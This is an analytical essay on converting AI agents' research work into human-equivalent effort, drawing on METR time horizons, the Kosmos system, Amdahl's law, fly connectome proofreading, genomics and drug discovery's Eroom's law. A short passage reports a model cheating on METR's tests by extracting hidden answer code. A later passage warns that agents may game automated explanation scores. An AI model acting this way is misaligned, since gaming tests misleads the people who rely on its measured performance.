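METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the best-known attempt to relate agents' abilities to human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete in about half of attempts.

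METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, then finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

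The horizon has grown quickly. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

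The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests had few very long tasks at the time, and that the human times for these were often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

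Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not give the exchange rate the comparison needs, because it measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent takes. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much between computing providers.

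Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An hour of its time could replace several expert hours on a task it always solves but none on a task it always fails.

Comparing two time horizons is also difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

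Someone planning an interpretability project can still use the time horizon to judge which experiments an agent could probably do alone, by estimating how long each would take a person. But the project's total length is the wrong number to compare with the horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. Labeling 30 million features is similar. Working out how features combine to produce a behavior is closer to one long task, because each result changes what the researcher should try next.

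METR's tasks also differ from research. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions. In the earlier tests, a program could check the answers. The people timed for comparison were new to each problem, so experts who know a project well would probably be faster.

The November update included work that needs more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is much like designing an interpretability experiment, because both require a test that measures the right thing.

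Reports from inside companies also give shorter horizons. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents complete 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On METR's tests, models succeed at a similar rate on tasks that would take a person about a week.

The gap looks similar at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons were converted from a general capability score, not measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some delegated tasks may also have been badly specified or impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But interpretability research also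 includes badly specified questions, so the internal figures are probably a better guide to how agents would perform there.

### Kosmos and the six-month claim

Edison Scientific, which builds AI systems for research, makes a much bolder conversion. In the company's announcement *Kosmos* (2025), Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks claim that one run of its system Kosmos does the work of about six months by a scientist with a PhD. In each run, Kosmos receives a dataset and a research goal from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. It repeatedly analyzes the data, searches the literature and proposes new hypotheses, then writes a report.

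The figure comes from a survey of seven scientists who gave Kosmos a research goal, read the results, and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months. Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offer two other calculations in support of the figure.

The technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a scientist would need to do the work in an average agent run. It assumes that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours to do one data analysis. An average run covers 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, which comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or 707 hours in total. At 174 working hours a month, this is 4.1 months.

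The other calculation uses three findings that scientists had already made and Kosmos reproduced. The original work took about four months in each case. Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. The original paper for one of the three was also public before Kosmos's language models finished training, so the models may have seen it.

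The three results are close, but they measure different things. The sum of hours counts activity, but a scientist might reach the same conclusion after reading 50 papers instead of 1,500. By METR's rule, the reading is a 15-minute task done 1,500 times. The survey and the reproduced findings measure the human time needed for a result, which is closer to what a forecaster wants, but they cover only a few projects, and Edison Scientific chose which ones to report.

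Accuracy matters too, because a person-month of work doesn't bring a project closer to its end if the conclusions are wrong. Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis. It was lowest, at 57.9%, for statements that combined data and literature into an interpretation, which is the part of the work closest to understanding. That last figure is rough, because the percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretations.

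Longer runs also produced less per cycle. When Kosmos went from 5 cycles to 20, the scientists' estimates of equivalent human time only about doubled. Mitchener and colleagues correctly describe this as evidence that output grows with computing effort. Rodriques and Hinks add that Kosmos is more likely to pursue irrelevant statistical patterns in longer runs, and that beyond some length, runs might become less valuable.

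Taken literally, the sum of 707 human hours means that one hour of a 12-hour Kosmos run equals 59 human hours. The survey's figure is 89. But a run consists of about 200 agent sessions, some in parallel, so each session accounts for only about 3.5 of the 707 hours. A forecaster who enters Kosmos in the formula would have to decide whether to count it as one agent or 200, and neither number is obviously right.

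The six-month figure can help a scientist decide whether to spend $200 on a run with a similar dataset. It doesn't show that a thousand runs equal 500 years of research, because many runs would repeat the same analyses or follow the same false leads.

Rodriques and Hinks argue that METR's measure is too simple. They point to an earlier literature-search agent based on GPT-4o that wrote well-cited encyclopedia articles, although METR's horizon for GPT-4o was only a few minutes. METR largely agrees that horizons differ between kinds of work, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Converting agents' interpretability work into human hours would therefore require data from interpretability projects, and hardly any of these report how many human hours the agents replaced.

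### Amdahl's law

Even a very fast agent can't shorten work that it doesn't do. Amdahl's law, which engineers originally used to predict the gain from adding processors to a computer, puts this into numbers:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on work that agents speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about 9 times faster. If only half the work runs 100 times faster, the project goes about twice as fast.

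| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the example at the start of this section, replacing 50 researchers with 5,000 agents made the work 100 times faster. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the work, such as choosing the questions and judging the answers. That is one person-year, which takes 50 researchers about a week. The agents finish the other nine person-years in 16 hours. The project then takes eight days instead of 17 hours, and using a million agents would shorten it by less than a day. If people have to do half the work, the project takes just over five weeks.

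So human work restores a lower limit, but only if its share stays fixed. That share may shrink as agents learn to do more of the work. It may also grow. The law assumes that faster experiments don't create extra work elsewhere, but thousands of doubtful results would give people more to check.

Companies that use agents for AI research report mixed evidence on how much human work limits that research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than coding and experimentation because research has many possible bottlenecks.

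METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more support for large speedups. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the findings well.

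Amdahl's law explains why a twofold speedup is hard to interpret. Half the work might now take almost no time, in which case better agents won't help much until they can do the other half. Or all of the work might be going twice as fast, and better agents could speed it up much further. The assessment also concerns AI capabilities, which benchmarks can measure. In interpretability, it is harder to tell whether a result is right, so people may have to do a larger share of the work.

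### Computing cost, elapsed time and review hours

If person-years no longer work as a unit of effort, the obvious candidate to replace them is computing cost, since companies already record it and it applies equally to one agent or a thousand.

However, the price of a given amount of work varies widely. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord used METR's data to estimate the cost of having agents do work that would take a person one hour. At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, the cost ranged from $0.40 to $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of work on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks.

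At these prices, the 10 person-years in the example, or about 20,000 hours, could cost from $8,000 to $2.4 million. Ord cautions that some of the OpenAI prices were estimates and may be several times too high. The method may also overstate the cost of a typical task, because it uses a spending limit high enough for the most expensive successes. Prices have also changed since then. Computing dollars have the same weakness as person-years, because the amount of research a dollar buys changes each year. They also don't measure yield.

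Measuring elapsed time avoids the need for exchange rates. A forecaster could record how many months different teams took to get from a question to an explanation that passed the tests of understanding, and see whether that time is falling. The total would include waiting, failed attempts and steps that have to happen in order. But elapsed time is also what the forecast is supposed to predict. Past times depend on the staff and computers the field had, so they don't show how fast it would move with ten times as many agents.

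Expert review hours count the time qualified people spend deciding whether findings are correct. In the example of the 100,000 hypotheses, suppose each positive result takes half an hour to check. The researchers' 20 results need 10 hours of review, or about 40 minutes per correct finding. The agents' 5,150 results need 2,575 hours, or 16 hours per correct finding. This unit shows how few of the agents' results are correct, which the number of experiments and the computing bill would not.

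For now, review hours are probably the best replacement for person-years, because qualified reviewers are still scarce and nobody can copy them. But records of old biology projects seldom separate review from other work, so review hours are hard to use in a historical comparison. And if agents learn to review reliably, people will be able to get more review by adding computing power, too.

### Can the comparison be rescued?

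One reply to the collapse argument is that person-years were never comparable across fields, so agents didn't make the comparison invalid. A year of mouse surgery and a year of coding were always different kinds of work, and nobody knew how many findings either field needed.

Agents weaken the case for effort-based comparisons with biology, partly because they add a new kind of error. When people did all the work, a forecaster who misjudged the value of a person-year by a factor of ten would have produced an estimate that was wrong by about the same factor. That error stayed roughly constant because the number of researchers and their abilities changed slowly. With agents, the number of workers can change a hundredfold in a year, and the kinds of work they're capable of can change too.

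A stronger reply is that agents speed up biology too. The conversion from biology to interpretability uses only ratios, so if agents made both fields ten times faster, the ratio between them would stay the same. This is plausible, since most of Kosmos's reported discoveries are in biology. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) also describes AI systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones.

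But agents are unlikely to speed up both fields equally. Most interpretability experiments run entirely on computers, which is why Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Kosmos works with data that people have already collected, and Edison Scientific was still testing some of Kosmos's discoveries in the laboratory when it announced them. Automating a laboratory also doesn't make cells and animals grow faster.

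If agents make 90% of interpretability work and half of biology work 100 times faster, interpretability overall becomes about 9.2 times faster and biology about 2 times faster. A ratio calculated before agents would then be wrong by a factor of about 4.6. A forecaster could correct for this by measuring how much of the work agents do in each field.

The other number in the conversion, the time biology took, is a harder problem. The completed projects that could supply it, such as the worm's wiring diagram, predate agents. To have agents on both sides of the ratio, a forecaster needs a large biology project that agents helped with from start to finish, and biologists have not had these agents long enough to complete one.

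## What happened in biology when machines took over the labor?

Biologists automated work long before they had research agents. The best-documented case is the mapping of the fruit fly's brain, because the teams recorded how many person-years of labor they still needed. Software removed nearly all the labor of tracing the fly's neurons, but explaining what the neurons do has gone more slowly. DNA sequencing and drug discovery show a similar gap.

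### Three maps of the fly

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* describes how researchers made the FlyWire connectome. They cut one female fly's brain, less than a millimeter wide, into 7,000 slices and photographed each slice with an electron microscope. A program then traced each neuron from slice to slice and rebuilt its shape in three dimensions.

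The program makes two kinds of mistakes. It splits one neuron into several pieces, or it merges pieces of different neurons into one. Human proofreaders look for odd shapes, check the original images, and correct the errors. Accuracy matters because a single false merge can attach a whole branch, with all its synapses, to the wrong cell.

An earlier map, the hemibrain, covers a large part of the fly's central brain. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports about 25,000 neurons and more than 50 person-years of proofreading over about two calendar years. FlyWire covers the whole brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) counts 139,255 neurons and estimates that proofreading took about 33 person-years.

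A third map covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the map contains 166,691 neurons and took 44 person-years of work. The table converts these totals into labor per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Map | Neurons | Proofreading | Labor per neuron |
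|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | about 25,000 | over 50 person-years | 4 hours |
| FlyWire (2024) | 139,255 | about 33 person-years | 28 minutes |
| Male nervous system (2025) | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 32 minutes |

Labor per neuron fell by a factor of about eight from the hemibrain to FlyWire, but the two maps contain different mixtures of neurons. More than half of FlyWire's neurons lie entirely within the parts of the brain that process vision. These neurons are short, so they have fewer branches to check. Their average length is 0.69 millimeters, compared with 2.13 millimeters for neurons in the central brain, according to Dorkenwald and colleagues.

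Labor per millimeter of neuron is a fairer measure. FlyWire's neurons total about 149 meters in length, so proofreading took about 27 minutes per millimeter. If the hemibrain's neurons were as long as FlyWire's central neurons, the hemibrain took nearly two hours per millimeter, and the improvement was roughly fourfold. The real improvement was probably somewhat larger, because the edge of the hemibrain cuts off many neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count only about 20,000 as nearly whole.

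The male map took slightly more labor per neuron than FlyWire, although it came later. Total labor did not fall much over the three projects either. The teams used better software mainly to make larger maps.

### The same work by hand

Sebastian Seung, who co-led FlyWire, gave the largest estimate of the labor the software saved. According to Princeton Engineering's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain*, he said the project would have taken almost 50,000 person-years without AI. The article does not give the calculation behind this number.

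Other leaders in the field have given much lower figures. Gerry Rubin started the fly project at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), where researchers later produced the hemibrain. He estimated at the outset that the work would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. Gregory Jefferis, another leader of FlyWire, told Fortune (2023) that tracing by hand would have taken roughly 2,000 person-years. Galili, Jefferis and Costa give the same number in *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* (2022) for the central brain alone, which has about 40,000 neurons.

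The two lower estimates both work out to 100 hours per neuron, since Rubin had about 100,000 neurons in mind. Seung's estimate of 50,000 person-years works out to about 700 hours per neuron, or more than four months of full-time work, though many of the neurons are less than a millimeter long. His estimate is probably several times too high, unless he was counting work besides tracing.

Galili and colleagues' figures imply that software cut the labor on the central brain by a factor of 67, from 2,000 person-years to about 30. Seung's estimate, divided by FlyWire's 33 person-years, gives a factor of 1,500. The people who ran these projects disagree by more than twentyfold about work that is already finished, so there is little reason to trust similar estimates of how much human labor interpretability agents can replace.

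Automation reduced the labor by a factor of 67, leaving 30 person-years of work for people. Amdahl's law applies here, since even an infinitely fast tracing program would not have removed that remainder. The example is hopeful because the remainder was only about 1.5% of the original work.

That share did not shrink on its own, because faster tracing increased the demand for people to check it. According to HHMI's 2020 account, the team of tracers and proofreaders under Ruchi Parekh grew to nearly 50 people within four years to keep up with the neurons that Google's algorithms were tracing faster and faster.

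Researchers have since begun to automate the checking too. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that helps proofreaders decide which pieces of neuron to join, and gets 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the effort. The last 10% take the other 80%, so each of these joins takes about 36 times as much labor as an easy one. When the program made joins automatically, it saved about 4 person-years and made the map's connections 1.3 percentage points more complete.

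*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could do the proofreading. Models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini were fairly good at identifying the type of fragment, with accuracies of 52% to 82%, but the best models still did worse than experts. Today's models are much stronger, but Januszewski and Jain, who work on brain mapping at Google, wrote in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

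### Missing synapses and revised cell types

These maps are "complete" only in a limited sense. FlyWire assigns the sending side of 94% of synapses to a proofread neuron, but the receiving side of only 45%. The rest are on tiny twigs that nobody has attached yet. In the male map, 40% of synapses have both sides assigned to proofread neurons. The maps are more useful than these figures suggest, because strongly connected neurons usually share many synapses, and some of those will be on the map. Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if it has at least five synapses.

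The labels on the neurons were a bigger problem. Researchers group neurons into cell types by their shape and connections, and most later studies refer to these types. The hemibrain had more than 5,200 types, and only a fifth of them had appeared in earlier research. The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed, with help from citizen scientists* reports that researchers could not find a third of the hemibrain's cells in FlyWire. They warned against defining cell types from a single brain.

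The labels improved when there were more brains to compare. Berg and colleagues recall that matching the hemibrain to FlyWire led to revisions of more than 44% of the cell types. When they matched FlyWire to the male map, they revised the labels of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. More proofreading of the hemibrain could not have produced this improvement, because many of the problems were invisible without a second animal. An agent that labels the features of a single language model, however carefully, may face the same problem.

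### What the maps explain about behavior

The maps have already saved a great deal of time on one kind of question. Finding out which neurons send signals to a particular neuron used to take months of genetic experiments or hand tracing. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a researcher can now look up the answer in seconds.

The maps have also helped explain behavior, most successfully where scientists already knew roughly what to look for. For example, earlier experiments had found a ring of neurons that tracks the fly's heading by combining its turns with landmarks, polarized light and wind. The hemibrain map confirmed this basic design and revealed more types of input.

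It also suggested how the fly might weight different signals. Galili and colleagues describe a consistent order along the branches of the compass neurons. Signals about the fly's own movement arrive closest to the root, where they probably have the most influence, followed by touch and wind, then vision, and finally signals related to sleep. The link between a signal's position and its influence is still a hypothesis based on anatomy. A neighboring region looked suited to adding up the fly's movements over a journey, and two later experimental studies found evidence that it encodes the fly's direction and speed of travel.

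*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of what the wiring can explain. The researchers turned the FlyWire map into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons, each of which fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each input, and a separate program predicts from the images whether the input excites or inhibits. The researchers could adjust only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

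The researchers then asked which cells make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The simulation activated 106 cell types one at a time and predicted that 11 of them would trigger the movement. The researchers tested this by activating the same cell types in living flies, whose neurons they had engineered to respond to light. Ten of the 11 triggered the movement, as did 4 of the 95 that the simulation predicted would have no effect.

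Shiu and colleagues report that their simulation predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether each of 106 cell types triggers the movement. The exact figure is 95%, but always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%, since only 14 of the cell types trigger it. The more impressive result is that the simulation found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, whereas 11 cell types picked at random would have included one or two. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar signals activated the relevant motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the success depended on the fly's wiring.

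This is good evidence of understanding because it predicts the effects of interventions as well as the brain's ordinary activity. But feeding is a favorable case, because the path from taste to muscle is short and lies entirely within the map, and years of experiments had already identified many of the cells along it.

More proofreading would not correct two of the simulation's errors. The simulation wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and may cause feeding by lifting that neuron's inhibition. The simulated neurons are silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, probably works through neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the simulation leaves out.

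All three maps omit other things that affect how a brain works. They show chemical synapses but not gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and they mostly leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Jefferis told UKRI that reliable simulations would need many different kinds of data.

The male fly map shows that researchers can get good questions from a new map faster than they can answer them. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form between the sexes. They are concentrated in areas involved in decisions, where they send the same sensory information into different behaviors. Researchers therefore know where to look for the causes of courtship and aggression. Berg and colleagues also describe a pair of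 cell types that may work against each other, judging by the wiring, but nobody has yet tested this in an animal.

Parekh described the problem in 2020: "The data is there. What do you do with it?" Four years later, Sven Dorkenwald told Princeton that FlyWire was "a beginning, not the end of the work."

### The worm since 1986

Biologists traced the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* by hand and published the diagram in 1986, so the worm gives a longer record of what happens after a nervous system is mapped. Its 302 neurons make roughly 7,000 connections. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) explains that even this diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

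Researchers could use the diagram to form hypotheses about individual neurons, but they could not work out the worm's behavior from it. A review published 33 years later, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019), concluded that the physical connections could not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behavior.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found one reason for this. They measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of the worm's neurons by activating neurons with light and recording how others responded. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also send chemical messages without a synapse, which no wiring diagram can show.

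Recent models do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, simulates neurons involved in moving forward and backward. Researchers can stimulate the model's neurons one at a time and compare the responses with those in real worms. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that models with a simulated body now reproduce specific worm behaviors, but they still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

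The same report estimates that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell 165-fold, from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The 40-year delay in understanding the worm reflects missing instruments and a small workforce as well as the difficulty of the problem. For much of that time, nobody could record most of the worm's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains.

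Interpretability researchers already have the complete recordings and connection strengths that worm biologists lacked. In an artificial network, no chemical signals travel outside the connections. If missing data were the only obstacle, interpretability should go much faster than the study of the worm.

### A microprocessor with no missing data

Jonas and Kording used an old computer chip to test whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. Even with a perfect map and perfect recordings of the chip, disabling parts one at a time gave misleading results, such as transistors that seemed specific to the game Donkey Kong.

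They also tried several other standard methods on the chip, which vigji lists in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*: measuring what each transistor responds to, treating the combined activity of a region like a brain wave, reducing the activity of many transistors to a few main patterns, and looking for correlations with behavior. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as some neurons seem tuned to features of an image, but none of the chip's transistors is there to represent brightness.

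The blogger, a neuroscientist, thinks the test is unfair to neuroscience because engineers design a computer in separate layers. People who design transistors and people who write video games don't need to know about each other's work. The layers communicate through fixed rules, so either can change without affecting the other. There is little reason for a single transistor to be related to what happens in a game.

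Unlike the chip, brains develop gradually through learning and evolution, and the only way to change a brain's behavior is to change how its neurons connect and respond. This ties the activity of individual neurons more closely to the outside world. Using the same methods that failed on the chip, neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular person, erased specific memories in animals, and predicted an animal's path from its brain activity.

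Training also changes a neural network gradually, based on how well it performs the whole task. The blogger guesses that this is why interpretability researchers find so many meaningful parts in networks. The explanation is plausible, and it supports comparing interpretability with biology rather than with reverse engineering a chip. But the blogger admits that finding parts that track the world, or even steering them, falls well short of fully explaining how a brain or a language model produces its behavior.

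One of the experiment's lessons also still applies despite the objection. A researcher or an agent studying an unfamiliar network could produce results as misleading as those from the chip, find them convincing, and have no textbook to check them against.

### Cheap sequencing and unknown functions

Data collection became more fully automated in genomics than in any other part of biology. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022. The price fell by a factor of about 180,000.

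Knowledge of what the sequences do has not kept pace. The Google DeepMind paper *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (Cheng, Novati and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had seen more than 4 million missense variants in people, but that experts had classified only about 2% of them as harmful or harmless. A missense variant is a change to a single DNA letter that alters one building block of a protein. The functions of whole genes can also be unknown. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, removed every gene that a bacterium could lose and still grow well. They did not know what 149 of the remaining 473 genes did, although later work has suggested functions for some of these.

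Cheap sequencing was still a great success. It lets doctors diagnose rare diseases and health agencies track a virus as it spreads, and neither use requires knowing what every gene does. Machines have also started to help with the study of function. AlphaMissense classified 89% of the 71 million possible missense variants as either likely harmful or likely harmless, but these predictions usually don't explain how a variant does damage.

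A search by AI agents in 2026 followed the same pattern. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, when CNN published *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

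The search used 950 agents for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours. If one agent is counted as one researcher, that is ten person-years of work in less than a day, but it is hard to say how much that work achieved. The agents found a candidate very quickly. Finding out its function takes laboratory experiments, which cannot be finished in that time.

The discovery may not have been new, either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, as The New York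 Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

The dispute matters for estimates of effort as well as for credit. If people told the agents where to look, the 21 hours exclude some human labor. If the agents drew on the Copenhagen team's work, the total should also include that team's years of research. Without a record of the instructions, nobody outside the company can tell how much the agents contributed.

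### Eroom's law

Drug discovery is the best-known case in which research became more automated and less productive at the same time. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backward, because Moore's law describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

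The tools had improved over the same period. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to make hundreds of times more drug-like molecules per person per year. Robots later tested these molecules against proteins involved in disease, at a tenth of the earlier cost. In the effort formula, r rose sharply, but y, the yield per experiment, fell even faster.

Several of the causes have nothing to do with automation. A new drug has to improve on the good drugs that already exist, including cheap ones whose patents have expired. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal, and companies with plenty of money tended to hire more people than they needed. Scannell and colleagues also blamed the industry's belief that brute-force testing of more molecules against more targets would produce more medicines. Their data cannot separate these causes cleanly, so the 80-fold fall does not measure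 the effect of automation.

*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that drug R&D productivity stopped falling around 2010 and began to improve. It attributed part of the improvement to better information about which targets cause disease, some of it from human genetics. If this is right, cheap sequencing eventually helped drug discovery by improving the choice of experiments.

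### Throughput against validity

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used decision theory to explain how so much extra testing could achieve so little. Companies can't test thousands of molecules in patients, so they test them on a stand-in, such as a protein in a dish or a mouse with an artificial version of the disease. The stand-in's validity is the correlation between its results and what happens in patients. They found that when good drugs are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules.

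A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose that every candidate has a true quality and a test score. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The true quality of a candidate is then

true quality = ρ × score + noise

where the noise is unrelated to the score and averages zero. A company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Picking by score does nothing to select for good noise, so the noise still averages zero, and

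expected true quality of the winner = ρ × E[max of N normal draws]

The last term is the expected highest score among N candidates, which is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. The table gives the expected true quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 2.89 |

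Testing 1,000 times as many candidates improves the winner by a factor of 2.5, and so does raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.75 with the same number of candidates.

The returns from testing more candidates also shrink quickly. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds only about another quarter. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds a fifth, as much as testing about 30 times as many candidates. This fits Scannell and Bosley's result. Improving the tests has a limit too, since ρ can't exceed 1, but a field with poor tests has a lot of room to improve them.

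In the model, a larger search finds a better candidate, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by much more. With a ρ of 0.30, the winner among 10 candidates scores 1.54 but has an expected quality of 0.46, so its score is about one standard deviation too high. Among 10,000 candidates, the winner's score is 2.7 standard deviations too high.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry's best stand-ins may have fallen out of use because they worked. An antibiotic that kills bacteria in a dish will often kill them in a patient, so companies found good antibiotics early and had less reason to keep looking. The diseases that remained, such as Alzheimer's, often have no good stand-in. The average validity of stand-ins could therefore fall even while every laboratory improved its methods.

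In interpretability, the candidates are hypotheses about what a feature or circuit does, and the stand-in is whatever automated score an agent uses to rank them. Agents have made N very large. There is some evidence that ρ is low for at least one common score, because researchers who checked OpenAI's neuron explanations found high error rates even among those GPT-4 was most confident about. If that is typical, finding a better way to score explanations would help more than having an agent write a thousand for each neuron instead of ten.

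The simple model understates how useful a large search can be because it assumes a single test. An agent could use a score that takes little compute to narrow 10,000 hypotheses to 50, then apply a more valid test to those 50 by changing the network and watching its output. But the model also treats the correlation ρ as fixed, which is too optimistic. An agent that can see its score may find explanations that exploit the scoring method, and the correlation would then be weakest among the highest-scoring results.

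Drug companies eventually learn how valid their tests were by seeing whether patients get better. Interpretability researchers can measure validity, ρ, only by testing on networks or functions whose workings they already know, such as those in FIND, or by comparing an agent's explanations with those of experts who have studied the same circuit.

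## Do agents explain parts of a network as well as experts do?

Several groups have compared agents with experts or tested them on networks whose workings the researchers already knew. Agents come close to experts at recognizing what a feature responds to, but they often fall short at showing what a part of the network causes. It is less clear whether letting agents choose their own experiments improves their results. In two of the main comparisons, an agent did about as well as a language model that wrote its explanation in a single pass.

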